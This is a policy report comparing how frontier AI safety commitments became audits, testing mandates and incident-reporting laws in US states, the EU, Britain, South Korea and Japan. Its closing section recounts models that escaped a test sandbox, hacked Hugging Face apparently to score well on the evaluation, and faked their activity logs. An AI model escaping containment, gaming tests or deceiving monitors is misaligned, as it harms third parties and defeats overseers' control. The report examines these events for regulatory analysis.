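Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The clause quoted in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) requires the developer to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole act. The quoted clause is narrower, so an auditor probably does not have to check, for instance, whether the company reported its safety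 incidents on time.

The legislature set conditions for both the auditor and the developer. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. But it may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking.

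The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. The Illinois bill's phrase "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" appeared earlier in the audit clause of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, so part of that bill has in effect become law in Illinois.

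An audit like this could have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers, because an outsider with access to the company's records would have had to decide whether the company had departed from its framework and sign the conclusion. But in Heron's case, the auditor would find nothing wrong, because the developer did what it had promised.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact, on the same grounds as for its framework. According to DLA Piper, no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. An investigator could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

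The penalties may also not cover a developer that fails to hire an auditor. Morrison Foerster lists failures to publish or report, false statements and breaches of the company's own framework as grounds for fines, but does not separately list failure to hire an auditor. A court might treat the missing report as a failure to publish, but the publishing deadline runs from the day the developer receives the report, which never happens if it hires no auditor.

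All three states let developers satisfy some duties by complying with equivalent federal rules. Only Illinois requires those rules to include independent audits, so developers there cannot avoid an audit by complying with federal rules that lack one.

### The White House accord

Less than three months after Illinois enacted its law, six companies voluntarily promised to hire outside auditors. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page document at the White House on September 29, 2026. All six companies had already agreed to the Seoul Commitments, as had Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the new document.

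The signed document has two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), uses "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The date, signatories and contents match, so both names refer to the same document, here called the accord.

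*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives their reports. The controls are meant to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems, which had happened during testing at three of the six companies.

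The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments on outside scrutiny. Seoul's Commitment VIII let a company explain that it involved no outsiders, while the accord has each company "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". But the auditor only checks whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", so it has nothing to report if weak controls work as the company intended. The accord also falls well short of the Illinois law, which sets conditions for independence, requires publication and is enforced by the Attorney General.

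Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a way to enforce it, and Trump still opposed federal legislation. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Federal law did not yet require these steps, but Illinois had codified the audit in July, and the EU had made monitoring of the largest models' risks a legal duty the year before.

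The accord had no deadlines until December 3, 2026, when the White House published some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors will thus start work a month before the companies must have the standards to be checked, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Still, if the companies meet their deadlines, they will have auditors a year before Illinois can require any.

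Reactions were mixed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described the commitment as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but noted that other questions remained unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

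### Should outside scrutiny be mandatory?

The main argument for requiring outside evaluators is that a company has a conflict of interest when it tests its own model. It loses money if the model fails, and the staff who design the test answer to the people who want to release the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that outsiders have different methods and expertise, so they may find problems that an honest internal team would miss. Advocates often make a comparison with finance. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to accounting firms, which verify what a company has reported about itself.

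The most serious objection to independent audits concerns expertise. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet the Illinois conditions at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even Trump told reporters, on the day he signed the accord, that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models.

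This objection applies more to evaluations than to audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and an outside evaluator has to solve that problem. A compliance auditor mostly has to check whether a company ran the test it had promised, which takes technical knowledge but no scientific breakthrough. An audit is therefore much easier to put into law, but for the same reason it would have missed the danger in Heron.

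Cost is a weaker objection, at least in Illinois, where only companies with revenues above $500 million need an auditor. An annual audit doesn't delay any particular release, but an outside evaluation before release can, and a few weeks' delay may matter more to a developer than the evaluator's fee. The Code also covers smaller companies, for which the burden could be real.

Secrecy is harder to judge. Every additional person who sees an unreleased model or a company's security plans could leak them, and a stolen frontier model could do more harm than a missed audit finding. On-site review and confidentiality agreements reduce that risk, but they can also weaken the audit. An auditor who isn't allowed to take notes will struggle to support a critical finding that the company disputes. A better compromise would let a regulator read the full report in confidence, but Illinois has not clearly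 provided for that.

Some auditors raise a different problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and sees a large loophole in the accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues for rules that would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the worry is sound. The developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire someone else next year, so the auditor may be tempted to be lenient. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but public regulators supervise them. Illinois has rules on AI auditors' competence and interests but doesn't license them, and the accord says only that they should be independent.

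Governments could license auditors. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. Virginia's SB 384, which has been enacted, directs officials to study whether a similar system is feasible. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on licensed assessors.

On balance, the objections justify caution about mandatory outside evaluation but are weak against mandatory compliance audits. A state that makes companies write their own rules needs some way to learn whether they follow them, and it cannot rely only on employees to report violations. The Code handles the shortage of evaluators reasonably by requiring outside testing but excusing a company that cannot find anyone qualified. That exception should matter less as more evaluators enter the market, provided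 that someone checks how hard the company looked.

### Outcomes for assessment and outside scrutiny

| Jurisdiction | Assessing the risks of models (Commitment I) | Explaining the role of outsiders (Commitment VIII) |
|---|---|---|
| California | Narrowed: large developers must follow an assessment method they choose themselves | Narrowed: developers describe how outsiders assess risks and safeguards, but not how they check adherence to the framework |
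| New York | Narrowed, from January 1, 2027 | Narrowed, from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Narrowed, from January 1, 2028 | Kept, from January 1, 2028, and extended: an outsider must audit compliance every year |
| European Union | Kept: the AI Act requires both risk assessment and model evaluation | Moved to guidance: the Code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| South Korea | Narrowed: a life-cycle duty for the largest systems, with a fine only for defying an order | Dropped |
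| United States (federal) | Moved to guidance: the accord calls for monitoring of models' capabilities | Moved to guidance: the accord calls for an outside auditor |
| United Kingdom | Moved to an institute's mandate: the AI Security Institute tests models | Dropped |

The federal labels are too favorable because the accord is a new promise by six companies that the president also signed. The other signatories of the Seoul Commitments have made no such promise to the White House.

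## Government testing and the mandates of safety institutes

A developer can replace private testers more easily than government ones. At Bletchley, governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release.

The UK government's record of that session makes each government responsible for testing the models developed in its own country, while countries where a model is released remain responsible for protecting their citizens. American companies build most of the leading models, so this wording gives the United States the largest role, and Britain mostly tests foreign models.

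The record doesn't mention any company agreeing to hand over a model. That promise appears a week later in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). According to the minister's department, the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models and had committed to letting Britain's new institute test them before deployment. The institutes' access to models therefore began as a promise that the public knew about mainly through a government's description.

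### What a mandate consists of

A public body's mandate is what it is allowed to do and the resources it has to do it. The weakest kind consists of a budget and agreements with companies. The government pays for testers, companies give them access, and either side can end the arrangement.

An executive instruction is firmer but binds only officials. A president or minister can order an agency to test models, but the order doesn't oblige companies to supply them, and a successor can cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's Executive Order 14110. A statutory power to demand access also binds companies, normally with a penalty for refusal, and only the legislature can remove it.

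A statute can create an institute without giving it any power over developers, so what the law lets the institute require of them matters more than whether the law mentions the institute.

### Britain: access by agreement

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament created it, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It has no legal powers, but it is well funded. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American center's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British budget, which implies that Britain spends around $80 million.

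The British institute has typically tested models before their public release, but in September 2026 it temporarily lost that access. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

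Less than three weeks later, the administration reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers may again give Britain early access without displeasing their own government. But the US government made both decisions, and Britain had no statute that let it demand the models.

In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that legislation would make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Parliament has passed no such law, so the institute's legal position is the same as in 2023, though its budget and experience have grown.

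### The American center

The American institute has changed its name twice. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), President Trump ordered the executive branch in the fall of 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is still a small unit in the Commerce Department, and no statute entitles it to access any developer's model.

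The center's access comes from agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. The two older agreements remain in effect after the center renegotiated them to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

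The May agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes. These versions help testers because a public model's refusal to answer a question about pathogens doesn't show whether the model lacks the information or its safeguards are blocking it. If the safeguards are blocking it, someone who later bypasses them would get the answer.

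The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or any controls it would impose after a worrying result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company must delay a release until testing is finished.

The center has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, its new director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

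Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress results that embarrass the industry, and outsiders cannot check whether it does while the center publishes nothing. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the center more attention and money, and they may be right about the money. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to support the center and fund it better.

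### Executive Order 14409

The administration came close to a stronger system in the spring of 2026. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would allow the release of models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. Some officials compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's required approval of medicines before they can be sold.

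The order that Trump signed on June 2 rules this out. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the part on frontier models works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
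2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order adds that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models.

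The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to give the model to its first outside partners, which may be earlier than the public release that some press accounts describe as the endpoint. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered two days of access would still comply with the order. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

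The order is also narrower than the Bletchley promise because only hacking ability makes a model "covered". A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the review. The center's agreements extend to biology and chemistry, but the order doesn't mention the center. It gives the Commerce Department, acting through the center's parent institute, only a consulting role.

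Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies had finished the framework by the August deadline. On August 4, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review it. The administration had no plans to show it to anyone else. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

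The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but that officials then declined to produce key documents.

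Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well on a published test and an attacker could learn from it. But the order calls only for the benchmarking to be classified. It doesn't require secrecy about how a company enters the review, what it must hand over or what happens afterward.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness: the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Adding an assessor would take time from an already very short 30-day review, but the centers could check the benchmark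 in advance and leave only the scoring for the review period.

### The EU's power to demand a model

Of the jurisdictions covered here, only the EU gives its frontier-model testers a legal right of access. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model to check the developer's compliance if the documents the Commission has requested are not enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

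The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can then request that the developer restrict or recall the model.

This is a power to investigate, and the Act does not provide for an official test before each release. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and on the first ground it must request documents before requesting the model. A company could easily release a model during that correspondence. The power has applied only since August 2, 2026, so there is little experience of how the Commission will use it.

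### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act calls on the science ministry to establish, designate or operate a safety institute that researches and analyzes AI risks. The institute had already opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the act (Lee 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The statute thus makes the institute harder to abolish, but the ministry holds the powers to inspect a company or suspend a service.

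According to Lee, critics of the act complain that it requires assessments, documents and reports but does little to ensure that the resulting systems are safe. An institute with a right to test models could address some of that criticism.

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on computer security and skills. The institute has published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. The AI law that Japan's parliament passed in 2025 contains no penalties and gives the institute no right to access developers' models.

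| Body | Legal basis | Right of access | Power to publish | Power to block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision; no statute | None; by agreement | Publishes research, but has no statutory power to disclose a company's information | None |
| US center (CAISSI) | Commerce Department decision; no statute | None; by agreement | Published findings until 2026, then stopped | None, though the Commerce Department can use export controls |
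| US review under Order 14409 | Executive order | None; voluntary, for up to 30 days | Benchmarking is classified | None; the order authorizes no permit system |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Yes, with fines for refusal | Limited by the Act's confidentiality rules | No advance approval, but the Commission can request restriction or recall |
| South Korea's institute | AI Basic Act | None of its own; the ministry can inspect | Publishes research | None of its own; the ministry can suspend a service |
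| Japan's institute | Government decision; no founding statute | None; by agreement | Publishes guides | None |

### The network of institutes

No single institute can easily test every frontier model in every language, and governments at Seoul planned to share the work. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" to advance the science of AI safety. They also intended to make their testing methods compatible and report on their progress.

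The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not been a party to the Seoul text; Germany and Italy had, but they took part only through the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping both "safety" and "institutes" from the title.

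The new name is a fair description of the work. In joint exercises, members have run the same tests on publicly available models, including tests in languages other than English and tests of AI agents, and compared their results. This helps them tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the tester. The exercises don't give any member early access to a model.

The September 2026 dispute showed how little the network can do when access to models is in question. Britain and the United States are both founding members, yet one asked companies to withhold their models from the other. The Seoul text did not forbid this, because it left sharing information about models optional.

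### Is access by agreement as good as a legal right?

The institutes have tested many frontier models without any power to compel a developer, which defenders of the voluntary system can cite in its favor. However, agreements are as good as a legal right only if four conditions hold.

First, the developers that matter must agree to testing, and most do. The American center's five partners include the companies behind the strongest public models. Anthropic reported that the British and American institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. In 2026, the American government worked closely with OpenAI before the July debut of GPT-5.6, and Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. Meta and Amazon attended the testing session at Bletchley, but neither is on CSIS's June 2026 list of partners. A law would cover both companies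 without their agreement.

Testers also need deep enough access, and agreements may secure it better than a legal demand. A cooperative company can supply a version without safeguards and have its engineers explain how the system works, while a reluctant one will give an investigator only what was demanded. In September 2025, OpenAI said that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. It also said that the American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

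The third condition is that access must last when it becomes inconvenient. The September request is clear evidence that this condition was not met. Both companies had an established relationship with the British institute, and a White House request, with no legal force that anyone has identified, was apparently enough to interrupt it. Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

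A British statute would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The companies could have told the White House that British law required them to cooperate, which is a much better answer than saying they preferred to. If Washington had then turned its request into a binding order, the companies would have faced two conflicting laws and might have delayed the British release.

Finally, somebody has to be able to act on a bad result. Agreements are weak on this point because neither the British nor the American institute can hold back a model, but a right of access alone would be no better. The EU has an advantage here because the Commission can both demand access to a model and request restrictions on it.

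A company that refuses testing faces different consequences in Britain and the EU. If the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that looked safe until an outsider tested it properly, refused to give the British institute access, it could still release the model on schedule and would lose only some goodwill. In the EU, it would risk a fine once the Commission had made a formal demand, although the model might already be on sale by then.

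In the United States, a developer could legally refuse the government access to its models, but refusing would be risky. After the export controls of June, Anthropic got its two models back on the market only by working with the government on their security. The following month, OpenAI and Google both gave the government early access. They might have done so anyway, since OpenAI already had an agreement dating from 2024, but "voluntary" access in the United States is now backed by a threat that doesn't exist in Britain.

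The government is also a large customer. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, argues that it could use its purchasing to turn voluntary frameworks into requirements without waiting for Congress. This would work on companies that want federal contracts, but the rest would have to be bound by legislation. Some policy groups requested such legislation as soon as Trump had signed the order, but a Senate bill to make access mandatory did not pass.

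Agreements have produced better testing than their critics might expect, and a government that passed an access law but neglected its testers would be worse off than Britain is now. But agreements fall short of a legal right on the third condition, because a developer is most likely to refuse a test when it expects a bad result or is in a hurry to release, which is when an outside test is most useful. Legislators could keep the agreements for everyday work and hold a statutory power in reserve for refusals.

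### Outcomes for government testing

Governments and companies made different promises at Bletchley, so the table separates them. It omits the American states because they were not parties to the summit.

| Jurisdiction | Governments' promise to see that outsiders test models | Companies' promise to allow the tests |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Moved to an institute's mandate | Moved to an institute's mandate: the institute tests by agreement |
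| United States (federal) | Moved to an institute's mandate, with a separate voluntary review of hacking ability | Moved to an institute's mandate: five companies have agreements |
| European Union | Moved to the AI Office's mandate, with a statutory power to evaluate | Narrowed: developers must give access on a formal demand, but not before every release |
| South Korea | Moved to an institute's mandate, which the AI Basic Act confirms | Moved to an institute's mandate: the institute studies risks but cannot demand a model |
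| Japan | Moved to an institute's mandate | Moved to an institute's mandate, on the same terms |

Article 92 allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate models but does not require it to, and nobody can penalize the office if it never does. The EU's entry in the middle column is therefore not "kept", although it arguably could be, since the office has everything it needs to carry out the promise.

The governments' other promise, to share test results with the countries where a model will be released, has survived less well. Neither the EU's AI Act nor South Korea's AI Basic Act requires this, and the British, American and Japanese institutes have no founding statute that could require it. The promise survives only as part of the network's cooperation, and each government still decides what to share.

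## Incident reporting

Testing before release will miss some dangers, and governments then depend on developers to tell them what went wrong. The summit texts contain very little on incident reporting. In Seoul, governments wrote that their cooperation "may include" monitoring safety incidents. The companies listed working "toward information sharing" as a current best practice but did not specify what they would share, with whom or when. None of their eight numbered commitments mentions incidents.

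Incident reporting is among the firmest legal duties to have come from the promises of the summit years. The EU and three American states have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents, usually within days, and large developers that fail to report can be fined.

### Where the duty came from

The G7 countries went further than the first two summits. On October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, their leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of talks known as the Hiroshima process. The code calls on developers to work toward "reporting of incidents", including to governments.

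In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. The framework is a questionnaire in which companies describe their practices, including how they manage incidents, but they can complete it without reporting any incidents.

The OECD has a separate common format for describing AI incidents. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) wrote that incident monitoring under the AI Act "seeks to align" with the OECD's work. This is direct evidence that soft law influenced a regulator, but the guidance concerns a different duty from the one for frontier models. The EU's interest in incident reporting also predates the Hiroshima code. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and negotiators later added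 a similar duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

Legislators had older examples too. States must notify one another of nuclear accidents, but laws on data breaches and cyberattacks are much closer to the new AI rules. California has required companies to tell people about stolen personal data since 2003. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives companies 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company that reports under either the GDPR or the AI Act does not admit wrongdoing or automatically face a penalty by doing so.

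New York's financial regulator has long required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The office that will receive the state's frontier AI reports is part of the same department and will use the same deadline. This suggests that the state borrowed the deadline from its cybersecurity rule, but does not prove it. According to the California Legislature, SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would also have given developers 72 hours to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting their models.

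These precedents explain why the reporting duty is firm better than the summits do. Legislators had no tested model for limiting dangerous capabilities, but they could adapt existing reporting laws that companies already knew how to follow.

### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

Suppose a tester finds a software flaw that would let Heron, an imaginary model, reach the internet from a closed test environment. The flaw is a vulnerability. If Heron uses it and an engineer disconnects the model before it does any damage, that is a near miss. If Heron gets out and shuts down a hospital's computers, that is an incident.

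A routine risk report is required even when no incident has occurred. For example, large developers must send the states summaries of risk from internal use.

The laws deal mainly with incidents and routine reports. Seoul's best practices encouraged companies to reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities, but those outsiders report to the company, not to a government. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". It calls for data on near misses only in reports on serious incidents to which they may be connected.

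### Definitions and deadlines

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
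4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

Only the fourth can require a report before anyone has suffered harm.

| Law | What must have happened | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What becomes public |
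|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No duty to publish incident reports |
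| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Frontier developers of any size, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Yearly anonymized report, from January 1, 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition | Frontier developers of any size, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Yearly anonymized report, from January 1, 2028 |
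| Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition | Frontier developers of any size, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Yearly anonymized report, by January 1, 2029 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The act requires a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, without defining a reportable one | Operators of high-performance AI, who send the results of their safety measures to the science ministry | None in the act for a particular incident | No public report |

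In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This authority could be the police, and need not be the agency that receives ordinary reports.

New York's 72-hour deadline was the result of negotiation. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only when an incident had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders won the shorter deadline and an earlier trigger for reporting, and both are now in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

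What starts the reporting period may matter more than its length. A California developer could investigate for a month and argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished. In New York and Illinois, the period can start as soon as the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief. Press summaries often blur this difference. Capitol News Illinois, for example, counts the 72 hours from "identifying the incident". It also gives the property damage threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk as $1 million, but the figure in the Illinois General Assembly's text is $1 billion.

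Under Illinois's penalty clause, a large developer commits a violation if it fails to report an incident. Failing to have the annual audit performed is also a violation, so a company that hires no auditor can still be fined. Morrison Foerster's summary of the penalties omits the audit violation.

In Europe, the duty to report incidents is in the AI Act, but the fixed deadlines for general-purpose models are in the Code of Practice. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes these deadlines to the Act, whose own fixed deadlines apply to high-risk systems. A company that refused to sign the Code must still report without undue delay, but it could dispute how long a delay is acceptable.

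The Code also requires early reporting. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out, signatories must report when they reasonably suspect that their model caused the harm. The Code gives less guidance on how severe the harm must be, which leaves companies some leeway. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

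The amount of detail required varies widely. The American states ask for little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Under the Code, a signatory must follow its first report with updates to the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

All three states exempt individual incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, so the public will see very little of what the reports contain. Because so few companies are above the compute threshold, officials may have to describe an incident very vaguely to keep the developer anonymous.

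South Korea's law is the least specific. According to Lee, Article 32 contains its safety duties for high-performance AI, which ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes as "safety and incident response obligations". An operator must be ready for an incident, but Article 32 sets no deadline for reporting one to the ministry.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access.

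*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, gives the dates that any reporting deadline would depend on. OpenAI's models began their escape around July 9 by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them score well on the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on July 18 or 19, and on July 21 it announced that its models were responsible.

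California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. The attack caused no known injury and limited financial damage, so only the fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written soon after the disclosure, examined whether the attack met this definition. The models might have deceived OpenAI, or they might only have used every available means of solving the task. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the last element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy.

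KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is a broader exception than the one in the State of California's text, which excludes only deception that an evaluation was designed to produce.

State officials decided that no report was due. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Later that month, METR's investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear way of deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring, so the first element is easier to establish now than when Snow testified.

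The last element is open to dispute. The statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, and agents that can break into one company unaided might break into another where the damage would be far greater. But OpenAI could answer that the attack revealed a general improvement in hacking ability, and that nothing about it pointed to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The case for a mandatory report is stronger than the state acknowledged in August, though a court could reasonably rule either way.

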